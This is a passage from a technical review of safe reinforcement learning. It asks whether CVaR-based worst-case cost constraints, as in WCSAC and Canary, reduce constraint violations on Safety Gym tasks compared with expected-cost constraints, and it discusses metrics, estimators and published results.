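# Do worst-case cost objectives reduce constraint violations in safe reinforcement learning? The experimental evidence

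## Constrained reinforcement learning, Safety Gym and tail risk

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to do a task while limiting how much unsafe behaviour they show. An agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns each observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. They then adjust the policy to make actions with high predictions more likely.

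Most safe reinforcement learning methods limit the agent's average amount of unsafe behaviour. Since 2021, several groups have instead limited the average over the worst outcomes, and have reported fewer and smaller violations on simulated robots. Both approaches start from the same formal problem.

### A cost beside the reward

The simplest way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something dangerous. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explained that this is hard to get right because nobody knows in advance which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing at all. They also noted that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing danger further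 no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit on danger captures this, whereas a penalty still applies to every unit of danger below that point.

They proposed that the field standardise on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem with a reward to maximise and a separate cost that must stay within a limit. At each step the environment returns a reward and a cost c, usually 1 for unsafe behaviour and 0 otherwise. The episode cost C is the sum of these costs over one episode, and the designer sets a budget d for it. Writing R for the return and π for the policy, the standard problem is

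$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad C=\sum_t c_t .$$

The expectation averages over everything random: where the agent starts, how the scene is laid out, how the environment responds, and which actions the policy happens to draw. (Training code usually discounts later costs, often by a factor of 0.99 per step, whereas published evaluations mostly add up the raw costs. A method that constrains the discounted sum has to convert d to match.)

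A policy can satisfy this expected-cost constraint and still exceed the budget in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the worst-case soft actor-critic, gives a two-step example. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or do nothing, for no reward or cost. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which satisfies the constraint, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice, at a cost of 2. Those episodes exceed the budget by only 0.05, so the example shows more about how often an agent can exceed a budget than by how much. Large overshoots need a different kind of cost distribution, in which most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones.

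### How the safety weight rises and falls

The commonest way to enforce the budget is to put a price on cost and let the price move. The price is the safety weight λ, in mathematical terms a Lagrange multiplier, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d).$$

If the expected cost is above d, the inner minimisation drives λ up without limit, so no policy that overspends can be a solution. If the cost is below d, λ drops towards zero and the agent is free to chase reward. In practice the training program alternates between two updates. It improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and it then adjusts the weight according to the latest estimate of average cost, Ĉ:

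$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. With a budget of 25, a batch of episodes that averages 60 pushes the weight up in proportion to 35, and a batch that averages 10 lets it fall in proportion to 15.

The weight on cost lags behind the behaviour it is meant to correct. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts it at 0.001 in its PPO-Lagrangian runs, so the agent begins training almost unconstrained. The paper reports that a higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can stop the agent from learning the task. Updating the weight in large steps makes cost swing back and forth across the budget, while small steps slow training. In the paper's experiments, a PID controller damped these swings by also responding to the trend and accumulated history of the error.

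For a study of tail risk, the more important feature of this update is that it uses so little information. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation term, even if their costs are distributed differently across episodes. They add that with neural networks, the procedure does not guarantee that the policy meets even the mean constraint.

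### The baseline algorithms

A handful of algorithms recur as baselines in nearly every experiment on the subject.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), learns from fresh experience and clips its objective, so that an update gains nothing by moving an action's probability far from its previous value.
- PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a safety weight, so that predicted cost counts against predicted reward in each update. TRPO-Lagrangian does the same for trust region policy optimisation, an older relative of PPO that puts an explicit cap on how far the policy can move in one step.
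- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), has no slowly adapting weight; at every update it solves a small optimisation problem for the best nearby policy whose estimated cost is within the budget.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and reuses it many times, which makes it economical with data, and it pays the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
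- SAC-Lagrangian adds a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of taking an action in a state, and a safety weight that goes up when those predictions exceed the budget and down when they do not.

SAC-Lagrangian is the most important comparison for what follows, because the worst-case soft actor-critic is SAC-Lagrangian with a different safety critic. Yang and colleagues describe SAC-Lagrangian's critic as an ablation of theirs, meaning a version with one component removed. A comparison with PPO-Lagrangian or CPO is less informative because it changes the whole learning algorithm along with the constraint.

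### Safety Gym

The usual test bed is Safety Gym, a set of environments that OpenAI released on 21 November 2019 for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Ray and colleagues built it on MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a four-legged walker with three controls per leg. Each robot has three possible tasks: reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box to a series of positions (Push). Each combination of robot and task has three levels, from 0, with nothing unsafe in the scene, to 2, where unsafe elements are dense. That gives 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point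 robot on the Goal task at level 1.

The unsafe elements include hazards (circles on the ground), fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Hazards matter most in the experiments on worst-case methods. The robot can drive through a hazard, but it incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps. An episode cost of 100 may therefore come from one long stay in a single hazard or from many brief crossings.

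Safety Gym rearranges the scene at random at the start of every episode to stop agents from memorising a route. One fixed policy therefore has very different costs on different runs, because only some layouts leave a clear path to the goal. Without this variation, the cost distribution would have a much smaller tail to constrain.

Ray and colleagues also published baseline results from three seeds (independent training runs) per environment. The table gives averages over the 18 constrained environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. Excess cost is how far the average episode cost exceeds 25.

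| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but missed the budget on virtually every environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. On the Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's scaled return was 0.0 because the robot stayed safe by not doing the task. All the cost figures are average episode costs. Ray and colleagues mention that the CMDP framework could accommodate a constraint on the worst share of outcomes, but none of their baselines uses one.

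### Safety-Gymnasium and the velocity tasks

Safety Gym depended on a software interface to MuJoCo that lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium, which keeps the original robots and tasks and adds new ones. They also included a library of 16 algorithms. Most recent studies use this version.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one vase in PointGoal1, placed at random in a square three units across. Touching the vase incurs no cost. The reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a slightly larger square, and touching a vase there does incur a cost. The robot perceives objects through simulated lidar, a ring of 16 distance readings around its body. The *Objects* page explains that each class of object has its own lidar,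 which ignores all other classes, and that by default the program calculates the readings from the objects' known positions instead of tracing rays. The agent has only local observations and no map of the scene, but it never has to work out which objects are dangerous, so success here is limited evidence about dangers nobody has labelled.

In the velocity tasks, standard MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant, Walker2d, Humanoid, Swimmer) earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. Between releases, Hopper's limit roughly doubled, from 0.373 to 0.740, and Humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41, so results for those two robots are not comparable across the two releases, even under the same task name.

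The velocity tasks have no obstacles or random layouts, and the cost budget is much easier to meet. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on six of these tasks with a budget of 25, and average cost was within budget in 44 of the 48 combinations. On HalfCheetah, unconstrained PPO broke the speed limit on about 933 steps per episode. PPO-Lagrangian reduced that to zero, but return fell from 7,014 to 3,025. Halving the speed should roughly halve the return, so most of that loss probably comes from the speed limit and is weak evidence against the algorithm.

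Results were worse on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 12.5, compared with 26.3 for unconstrained PPO, and still had an average cost of 37.6. It exceeded the cost budget on six of the 20 level-1 navigation tasks. This complicates any comparison with tail-based methods, since some of the violations by mean-constrained agents happen because training failed to keep the mean cost within budget, and would happen even if the mean were the right quantity to constrain.

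### Value at risk and CVaR

Two statistics from finance describe the expensive end of a cost distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the episode cost is at most x, and let α be the share of worst outcomes of interest, so that α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. The value at risk is the cost at the edge of that share:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = F^{-1}(1-\alpha).$$

Value at risk marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things get beyond that point. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the tail itself:

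$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the largest possible cost. It is easy to estimate at α = 0.1, for example, where Tetteh and Fleming run a trained policy for 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs. Some authors write 0.9 for the same quantity because they count the share of outcomes left out, but every α below is the share included in the average.

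Tetteh and Fleming illustrate why the choice of statistic matters with an example. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and a policy has 90 episodes with cost 0 and 10 with cost 100. The mean cost is 10, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The policy therefore satisfies an expected-cost constraint but violates a tail constraint, which requires the CVaR to stay within the budget.

In this example, the CVaR is 10/α for any α of 0.1 or more. At α = 0.5 it is 20, so the same policy passes, and it fails only when α is below 0.4. Saying that a policy "satisfies a tail constraint" therefore means very little unless we know α, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the experiments in this literature.

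The value at risk at α = 0.1 is 0, because exactly 90% of the episodes have zero cost. A common shorthand, which Yang and colleagues also use, defines CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the value at risk. Every episode here has a cost of at least 0, so the shorthand wrongly gives the plain mean, 10, while the integral gives 100. The two agree for smooth distributions such as the Gaussian that Yang and colleagues fit, but episode costs in Safety Gym are counts, and a careful agent will have many episodes with zero cost.

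### What "worst-case" means, and the claim under test

In "worst-case soft actor-critic" and most of the papers that followed it, "worst case" means a tail average of this kind, not a guarantee over all outcomes. For example, if a policy has 99 episodes at cost 0 and one at cost 250, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25. It therefore exactly meets a tail constraint with a budget of 25, even though one episode has ten times that cost.

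Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, instead require a real guarantee, that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is zero. They argue that no positive cost budget makes sense where any cost means catastrophe. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another usage in work on CPO, where the worst case is a bound on how large a constraint violation a single update can cause, and the constraint is still on average cost.

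Yang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a CVaR constraint gives "better risk control compared to expectation-based methods". A testable version of this claim is that, on the same task and with the same budget, an agent trained under a tail constraint will exceed the budget less often, and by less, than one trained under an expected-cost constraint.

Some reduction in violations should follow almost by definition from constraining CVaR instead of the mean. CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so the tail constraint is stricter for a given budget, and any stricter constraint that training manages to enforce ought to reduce violations. An agent held to an average cost of 5, for example, would presumably exceed 25 less often than one held to an average of 25. Whether attention to the tail adds anything beyond strictness is harder to establish and requires comparing the tail-constrained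 agent with a mean-constrained agent on a lowered budget, at about the same return.

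## How constraint violations are counted

Papers on safe reinforcement learning count constraint violations differently, sometimes under the same name. Tetteh and Fleming use "safe%" for the share of episodes within budget. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, "% safe" is the share of training runs that meet the constraint. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, "Safe%" is the share of environments in which an algorithm's average episode cost is below 25.

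### Five measures that can disagree

Most published results use one or more of these:

- Mean episode cost, compared with the budget. Ji and colleagues report it as a multiple of the budget.
- The exceedance rate, which is the share of episodes whose cost is above the budget. A cost of 26 and a cost of 900 count the same.
- The CVaR of episode cost, which averages the worst share α of episodes.
- The cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. A budget of 25 in 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025.
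- The share of seeds that end unsafe, where "unsafe" means that the trained policy fails one of the other tests.

Suppose the budget is 25 and two policies each run for 100 episodes. Policy A has a cost of 10 in each of 60 episodes and 30 in each of the other 40. Policy B has no cost in 95 episodes and a cost of 300 in each of the other five.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 18 | 15 |
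| Exceedance rate | 40% | 5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 26 | 30 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 30 | 150 |

Policy B is safer by mean cost and exceedance rate, and policy A is safer by CVaR. A exceeds the budget eight times as often, but by 5 each time, compared with 275 for B. The better policy depends on how harm grows with cost, which the budget alone does not specify.

Tetteh and Fleming trained one agent on versions of PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards. With four hazards, 62% of episodes were within budget and the CVaR at α = 0.1 was 82. With sixteen hazards, 63% were within budget and the CVaR was 397. These are single training runs, so they are weak evidence about the effect of hazards, but they show that exceedance rates can be almost equal while CVaR differs by a factor of nearly five.

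If the CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the budget, at most 10% of episodes can exceed the budget. But a policy can stay within that 10% limit and still have a CVaR above the budget, as policy B shows.

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines violation rate as the share of episodes that incur any constraint penalty, which is equivalent to an exceedance rate with a budget of zero. A robot that spent five steps in a hazard in every episode would have a violation rate of 100% but an exceedance rate of 0% with the usual budget of 25.

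The cost rate covers all of training, so it can hide how the final policy performs. An agent that incurs a cost of 50 per episode in the first half of training and none afterwards has the same cost rate, 0.025, as an agent that incurs 25 per episode throughout. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses the cost rate because it studies safety during training. For an agent that will only learn in simulation, the cost of the final policy matters more.

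### What the critic predicts and what the test adds up

Tetteh and Fleming describe the risk quantities used in training and in evaluation as "related but not interchangeable". In evaluation, they add up the raw costs of complete episodes, with the policy always taking its average action rather than sampling one. A safety critic predicts only future costs, and discounts later ones more heavily. Some papers report training data as results. Wagner and colleagues, for instance, average cost over the last 50 training episodes, when the policy may still be changing.

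Discounting makes a large difference to the numbers. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37 and a cost 500 steps ahead for less than 0.01. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, convert the episode budget to this scale by assuming that cost arrives evenly, at d/T on each of the T steps:

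$$\bar d=\frac{d}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t=\frac{d\,(1-\gamma^T)}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the term γ^T is about 0.00004, so the converted budget is almost exactly a tenth of the original. A budget of 15 becomes 1.5, and 25 becomes 2.5. Without this conversion, an agent that spent a quarter of its time in hazards would have a discounted cost of about 25 and meet a limit of 25, even though it incurred about 250 per episode, ten times the budget.

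The even-arrival assumption is rarely true in navigation, where costs come in bursts. Suppose a robot spends 15 consecutive steps in a hazard and is otherwise safe. If those steps come at the start of the episode, the discounted cost is 14.0, more than nine times the converted limit of 1.5. If they begin at step 500, the discounted cost measured from the start is 0.09. The episode cost is 15 in both cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly correct, but they expect the conversion to be roughly right because their algorithm applies the limit to predictions made from states throughout the episode, including those where the robot is approaching the hazard at step 500.

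Applying the limit at every step creates a different gap, because the limit on future cost stays the same regardless of how much cost the agent has already incurred. For example, a robot stuck in a hazard might incur an undiscounted cost of 1 per step and have a 1 in 20 chance of freeing itself at each step, after which it incurs no more cost. Its expected future cost is 20 for as long as it is stuck, so it is within a budget of 25 even after 300 steps in the hazard. But 28% of such episodes end with a total above 25, and the worst tenth average about 65. A tail constraint at α = 0.1 would reject this policy, since the CVaR of its future cost is also about 65 at every step while it is stuck. However, the tail constraint would still give an agent that had already used up its budget the same allowance as one that had used none.

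The converted limit restrains the average cost. If expected discounted future cost never exceeds 1.5, the average total over 1,000 steps cannot exceed about 16.5, though an individual episode's total can. In practice, training enforces the limit less strictly than this, because Yang and colleagues use a single safety weight that responds to the average prediction over a sample of stored states. The weight can fall even while some states are well over the limit.

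One remedy is to let the agent observe how much of its safety budget it has used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* adds a "safety state" to the agent's observations, a number that is non-negative only while the constraint holds. This number shows how far the agent is from a violation, so two agents in the same place with different histories can behave differently.

### Ten bad episodes and a few training runs

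In an evaluation of 100 episodes, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst ten. If one of those ten has a cost of 300 instead of 50, the estimate rises by 25, which is the entire budget. Small samples also underestimate CVaR on average, because they often miss the rare episodes with the highest costs. The exceedance rate is also unreliable when violations are rare. A policy that exceeds the budget in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of showing no violations in 100 episodes.

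Tetteh and Fleming use the same list of random seeds to reset evaluation episodes, so the policies compared on a task start from the same 100 layouts. This makes comparisons fairer, but each tail estimate still comes from ten episodes.

Pooling several training runs gives a larger sample. Yang and colleagues ran the final policies from ten seeds for 100 episodes each on their Safety Gym tasks, and computed CVaR at α = 0.5 from the worst 500 of the 1,000 episodes. The difficulty is that a pooled tail mixes two kinds of variation. Consider two methods with ten seeds each:

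- Method X produces nine policies that always cost 10 and one that always costs 100.
- Method Y produces ten identical policies, each of which costs 10 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest.

The pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 is 28 for both X and Y. Averaging the per-seed CVaRs instead gives 19 for X and 28 for Y. X has a training problem, because one run in ten failed and the other nine have no tail, while Y has the problem that tail constraints are meant to solve. In general, the pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the per-seed values, because the worst runs can be overrepresented in the pooled tail.

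Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed applying CVaR separately to the final performance of a set of training runs, which they call risk across runs, and to repeated episodes of one fixed policy. They work with reward, so their tail is the low end of the distribution. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) follows this approach, measuring variation across runs separately from the CVaR of each trained policy. The distinction matters because a developer who trains in simulation can test ten policies and discard the bad one, but can't discard the bad episodes of a policy already in use.

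The per-seed average can also hide a failure, because method X scores 19 and passes a budget of 25 despite its failed run. Tetteh and Fleming guard against this by computing CVaR for each run and, in their main comparison, calling a method safe only if every seed is within budget. But most of their results have only three seeds, and a method that fails in a third of its training runs would pass all three about 30% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds, after finding that their confidence intervals shrank little beyond five.

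### Why rare violations are hard to train on

Small samples are also a problem during training, because the algorithm has to estimate the constraint from each batch of episodes before it can correct the policy. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess compare three ways of estimating whether a policy meets their constraint, which is to keep the exceedance rate at or below a small α.

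The most direct is an indicator, which scores each episode 1 if it exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. Another is to constrain CVaR at the same α, which is sufficient but stricter. Their own method, Canary, uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of episode cost. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and a mean below the budget:

$$P(C>d)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

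Canary tries to keep the right-hand side at or below α.

To compare the estimators, Tangri and Calliess use relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. For a batch of N episodes, and leaving out constants, they derive

$$\text{indicator: } \frac{1}{pN},\qquad \text{CVaR: } \frac{1}{\alpha N},\qquad \text{Cantelli: } \frac{1}{fN},$$

where p is the policy's true exceedance rate and f is the share of episodes with any cost at all. Each denominator is the expected number of episodes that carry information. Take a batch of 100 with α = 0.02, p = 0.01 and f = 0.9. The indicator learns from about one episode, CVaR from two and Cantelli from 90. As violations become rarer, the relative variance of the first two grows without limit, and that of the Cantelli estimate does not.

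These rates depend on assumptions about the cost distribution. For example, when episode costs have a maximum, the CVaR value can remain easy to estimate as α shrinks, but the gradient used to update the policy still becomes harder to estimate. Canary's advantage also requires dense costs, meaning that f is larger than α, so it disappears when almost all of the agent's episodes have zero cost.

Using only the mean and standard deviation makes the constraint very strict. At α = 0.02, it requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. If episode cost followed a Gaussian distribution, about two would be enough.

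Tangri and Calliess tested Canary at α = 0.02 with 30 seeds on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot incurs a cost for the energy it uses. PointGoal is their own version of PointGoal1 with a budget of 100, and IcyLake is a small grid where some tiles incur a cost. They compared Canary with CPO using the indicator constraint, CPPO (PPO with a safety weight on CVaR) and CVaR-CPO (CPO with a CVaR constraint). Each cell gives the exceedance rate, the share of seeds whose rate was at or below 2%, and the return, all measured over the second half of training.

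| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CPO, indicator | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| PPO, unconstrained | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |

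Canary had the lowest exceedance rate on every task. Poor tuning of the other methods is unlikely to explain this, at least for CPPO, the only method whose settings the experimenters searched over. But Canary had a lower return than CVaR-CPO on all three tasks. On PointGoal, the two had the same share of safe seeds, and every constrained method had a return more than 80% below the unconstrained one.

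The experiment does not separate the effect of a less noisy estimate from that of a stricter target. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run was still violating the Cantelli constraint in the second half of training, yet nearly all kept their exceedance rate below 2%. The policies met the original standard because Canary was training them towards a much stricter one. A fairer test of the estimator would lower CVaR-CPO's α or budget until its return matched Canary's, and then compare exceedance rates.

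The same runs show that Gaussian models of cost can greatly underestimate how often a policy exceeds its budget. On EcoAnt, the typical Canary policy had a mean cost about six standard deviations below the budget, where a Gaussian predicts an exceedance rate of about one in a billion. The actual rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, it was about 30,000 times higher than the Gaussian prediction. The original safety critic in the worst-case soft actor-critic makes this Gaussian assumption, but Tangri and Calliess left that algorithm out of their comparison because it learns from stored experience and their methods do not.

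## The worst-case soft actor-critic and its first results

The worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) learns from a store of individual steps, many of which come from earlier versions of its policy. It has no fresh batch of complete episodes to rank by cost, so it has to predict the tail of the cost distribution instead of measuring it. Yang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology combined two existing ideas, enforcing a CVaR constraint with an adjustable weight and training a critic that predicts the spread of future outcomes as well as their average.

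### Constraining CVaR with whole episodes

CVaR is awkward to train on because it is an average beyond a threshold, the value at risk, and that threshold moves whenever the policy changes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, dealt with this by using an equivalent definition in which the threshold becomes a free number ν:

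$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. The value of ν that gives the minimum is the value at risk. (Chow and colleagues write 0.95 where α here is 0.05.)

In each round, their algorithm runs a batch of N episodes and makes three updates:

- It moves ν towards the value at risk of the current policy.
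- It adjusts the policy to improve the main objective and to make costly episodes less likely. Only episodes that cost more than ν count as costly, and each one counts in proportion to its excess.
- It estimates CVaR as ν plus the total excess divided by αN, and uses this in place of the mean cost to adjust the safety weight.

The step sizes let ν adapt fastest and the safety weight slowest. Chow and colleagues proved that, with this ordering and some technical assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem. Yang and colleagues say this weight update partly inspired theirs, but they have no convergence proof for WCSAC.

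In one of Chow and colleagues' tests, a buyer has 20 steps to purchase an item. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and waiting costs 0.1. The aim is to minimize the average cost while keeping the CVaR of the total at or below 3 for α = 0.05. An unconstrained policy gradient method had a mean cost of 1.18 and a CVaR of 4.46. The constrained version had a mean and CVaR of 2.00, so the buyer paid 70% more on average to avoid the most expensive outcomes. The CVaR ended well below the limit, so part of that premium was unnecessary. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm settling in a local optimum.

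The same paper also tested a constraint on the value at risk instead of the CVaR, in an algorithm that learns a critic. Compared with the unconstrained version, this reduced the value at risk from 3.22 to 2.30 but raised the CVaR from 3.33 to 4.01, so high costs became rarer but the worst ones were larger. Constraining the CVaR in the same kind of algorithm reduced it to 2.21 and raised the mean cost from 1.11 to 1.34.

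The main difficulty with measuring the tail directly is that it takes a lot of data. Chow and colleagues set the number of sampled episodes to 500,000, of which only about 25,000 fall in the worst 5%. The first WCSAC experiments lasted three million steps, or 3,000 full-length episodes, so the worst tenth would be 300 episodes over all of training.

Chow and colleagues' critic-based algorithms also let the agent observe a running total of its cost, which WCSAC does not.

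### Predicting the tail from a mean and a variance

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) presents an algorithm that maximises the CVaR of the return, so the bad tail is the low end. It has no separate cost or cost limit. For each state and action, the critic predicts the mean and variance of the future return. If the return is roughly Gaussian, the algorithm can calculate CVaR from those two numbers with a formula instead of sampling the tail.

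They tested the method on two simulated driving manoeuvres, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. A collision gave a reward of −50, a completed manoeuvre gave more the faster it was, and an uncompleted one gave nothing. They had first tried raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000, but the resulting policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre. After training, they ran 100 trials in each of several settings with faster or denser traffic than the car had met before.

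On the left turn, the policy with α = 0.02 completed every trial without a collision, while PPO crashed in 15% to 49% of trials. On the merge, the car with α = 0.02 crashed in at most 1% of trials, but mostly because it rarely merged, completing only 1% to 7% of trials. DDPG, the mean-maximising algorithm that Tang and colleagues had extended, crashed in 1% to 5% of merge trials and completed all the others.

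In the same experiments, the new method with α = 1, which should make it equivalent to maximising the mean, crashed in 15% of left turns under training conditions, while DDPG crashed in none. Comparing α = 0.02 with α = 1 within the new method therefore makes caution look more valuable than comparing α = 0.02 with DDPG does.

The theoretical support for the method is also weaker than it appears. The proof that the policy update follows the correct gradient assumes a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, where the return has no spread and CVaR equals the mean. For random environments, the only support for the update comes from experiments.

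### How WCSAC works

WCSAC is SAC-Lagrangian with a safety critic of this kind. A two-step example from Yang and colleagues shows what the new critic adds. The agent has a cost budget of 1.95, moves with probability 0.9 at each step, and exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes. On the first step, the SAC-Lagrangian critic predicts a total cost of 1.9 if the agent moves and 0.9 if it stays. Both predictions are within budget, and neither indicates how often the agent will exceed it.

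WCSAC trains one network for the mean Q of the discounted future cost and another for its variance V. Writing c for the cost of the current step, and Q′ and V′ for the predictions at the next state and action, the mean satisfies the usual recursion:

$$Q=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q'].$$

The recursion for the variance, which Yang and colleagues took from Tang and colleagues, comes from squaring the future cost and subtracting the square of its mean:

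$$V=c^2+2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q']+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V']+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[Q'^2]-Q^2 .$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a shorter form:

$$V=\gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[V']+\mathrm{Var}[Q']\big).$$

The uncertainty about future cost thus combines the uncertainty that will remain after the next step with the uncertainty about which state and action will come next. The two-step example has no discounting, so γ is 1. After the first step, the agent moves with probability 0.9, so Q′ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.09. Nothing is uncertain after that, so the standard deviation is 0.3 whatever the agent does first.

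To train the two networks, the algorithm needs a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from its target. Yang and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. For two Gaussians, its square is

$$(Q_1-Q_2)^2+\big(\sqrt{V_1}-\sqrt{V_2}\big)^2 .$$

The loss has two terms. The squared error in the mean trains the mean network, and the squared error in the standard deviation trains the variance network. Keeping the networks separate makes the comparison with SAC-Lagrangian cleaner, because the mean network is the ordinary safety critic.

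The algorithm then combines the two predictions into a predicted CVaR:

$$\Gamma_\alpha=Q+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V},$$

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution. Under this formula, the only thing α does is set how many standard deviations to add to the mean. The table gives that factor, and the predicted CVaR for each first action in the two-step example.

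| α | Factor on √V | CVaR if the agent moves | CVaR if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 2.43 | 1.43 |

With a budget of 1.95, moving passes at α = 1 and fails at every smaller value in the table. Because a Gaussian has no upper limit, two of the predictions for moving are higher than 2, the maximum possible cost in a two-step episode. The error makes the estimate too cautious here, but for other cost distributions a Gaussian underestimates the tail.

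(Tang and colleagues print a different factor, φ(α)/Φ(α), which would be right only if α stood for a number of standard deviations instead of a share of outcomes. It gives 0.79 at α = 0.02, where the correct value is 2.42, and 0.29 at α = 1, where it should be 0. If their driving experiments used the formula as printed, the setting labelled 0.02 was about as cautious as a true α of 0.5, and the setting labelled 1 was not risk-neutral.)

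The policy then learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q^r(s,a)+\lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\big],$$

where Q^r is the predicted return, λ is the safety weight, and β sets the size of SAC's bonus for varied actions. SAC-Lagrangian has λQ in place of the last term. The safety weight minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,(\bar d-\Gamma_\alpha(s,a))\big],$$

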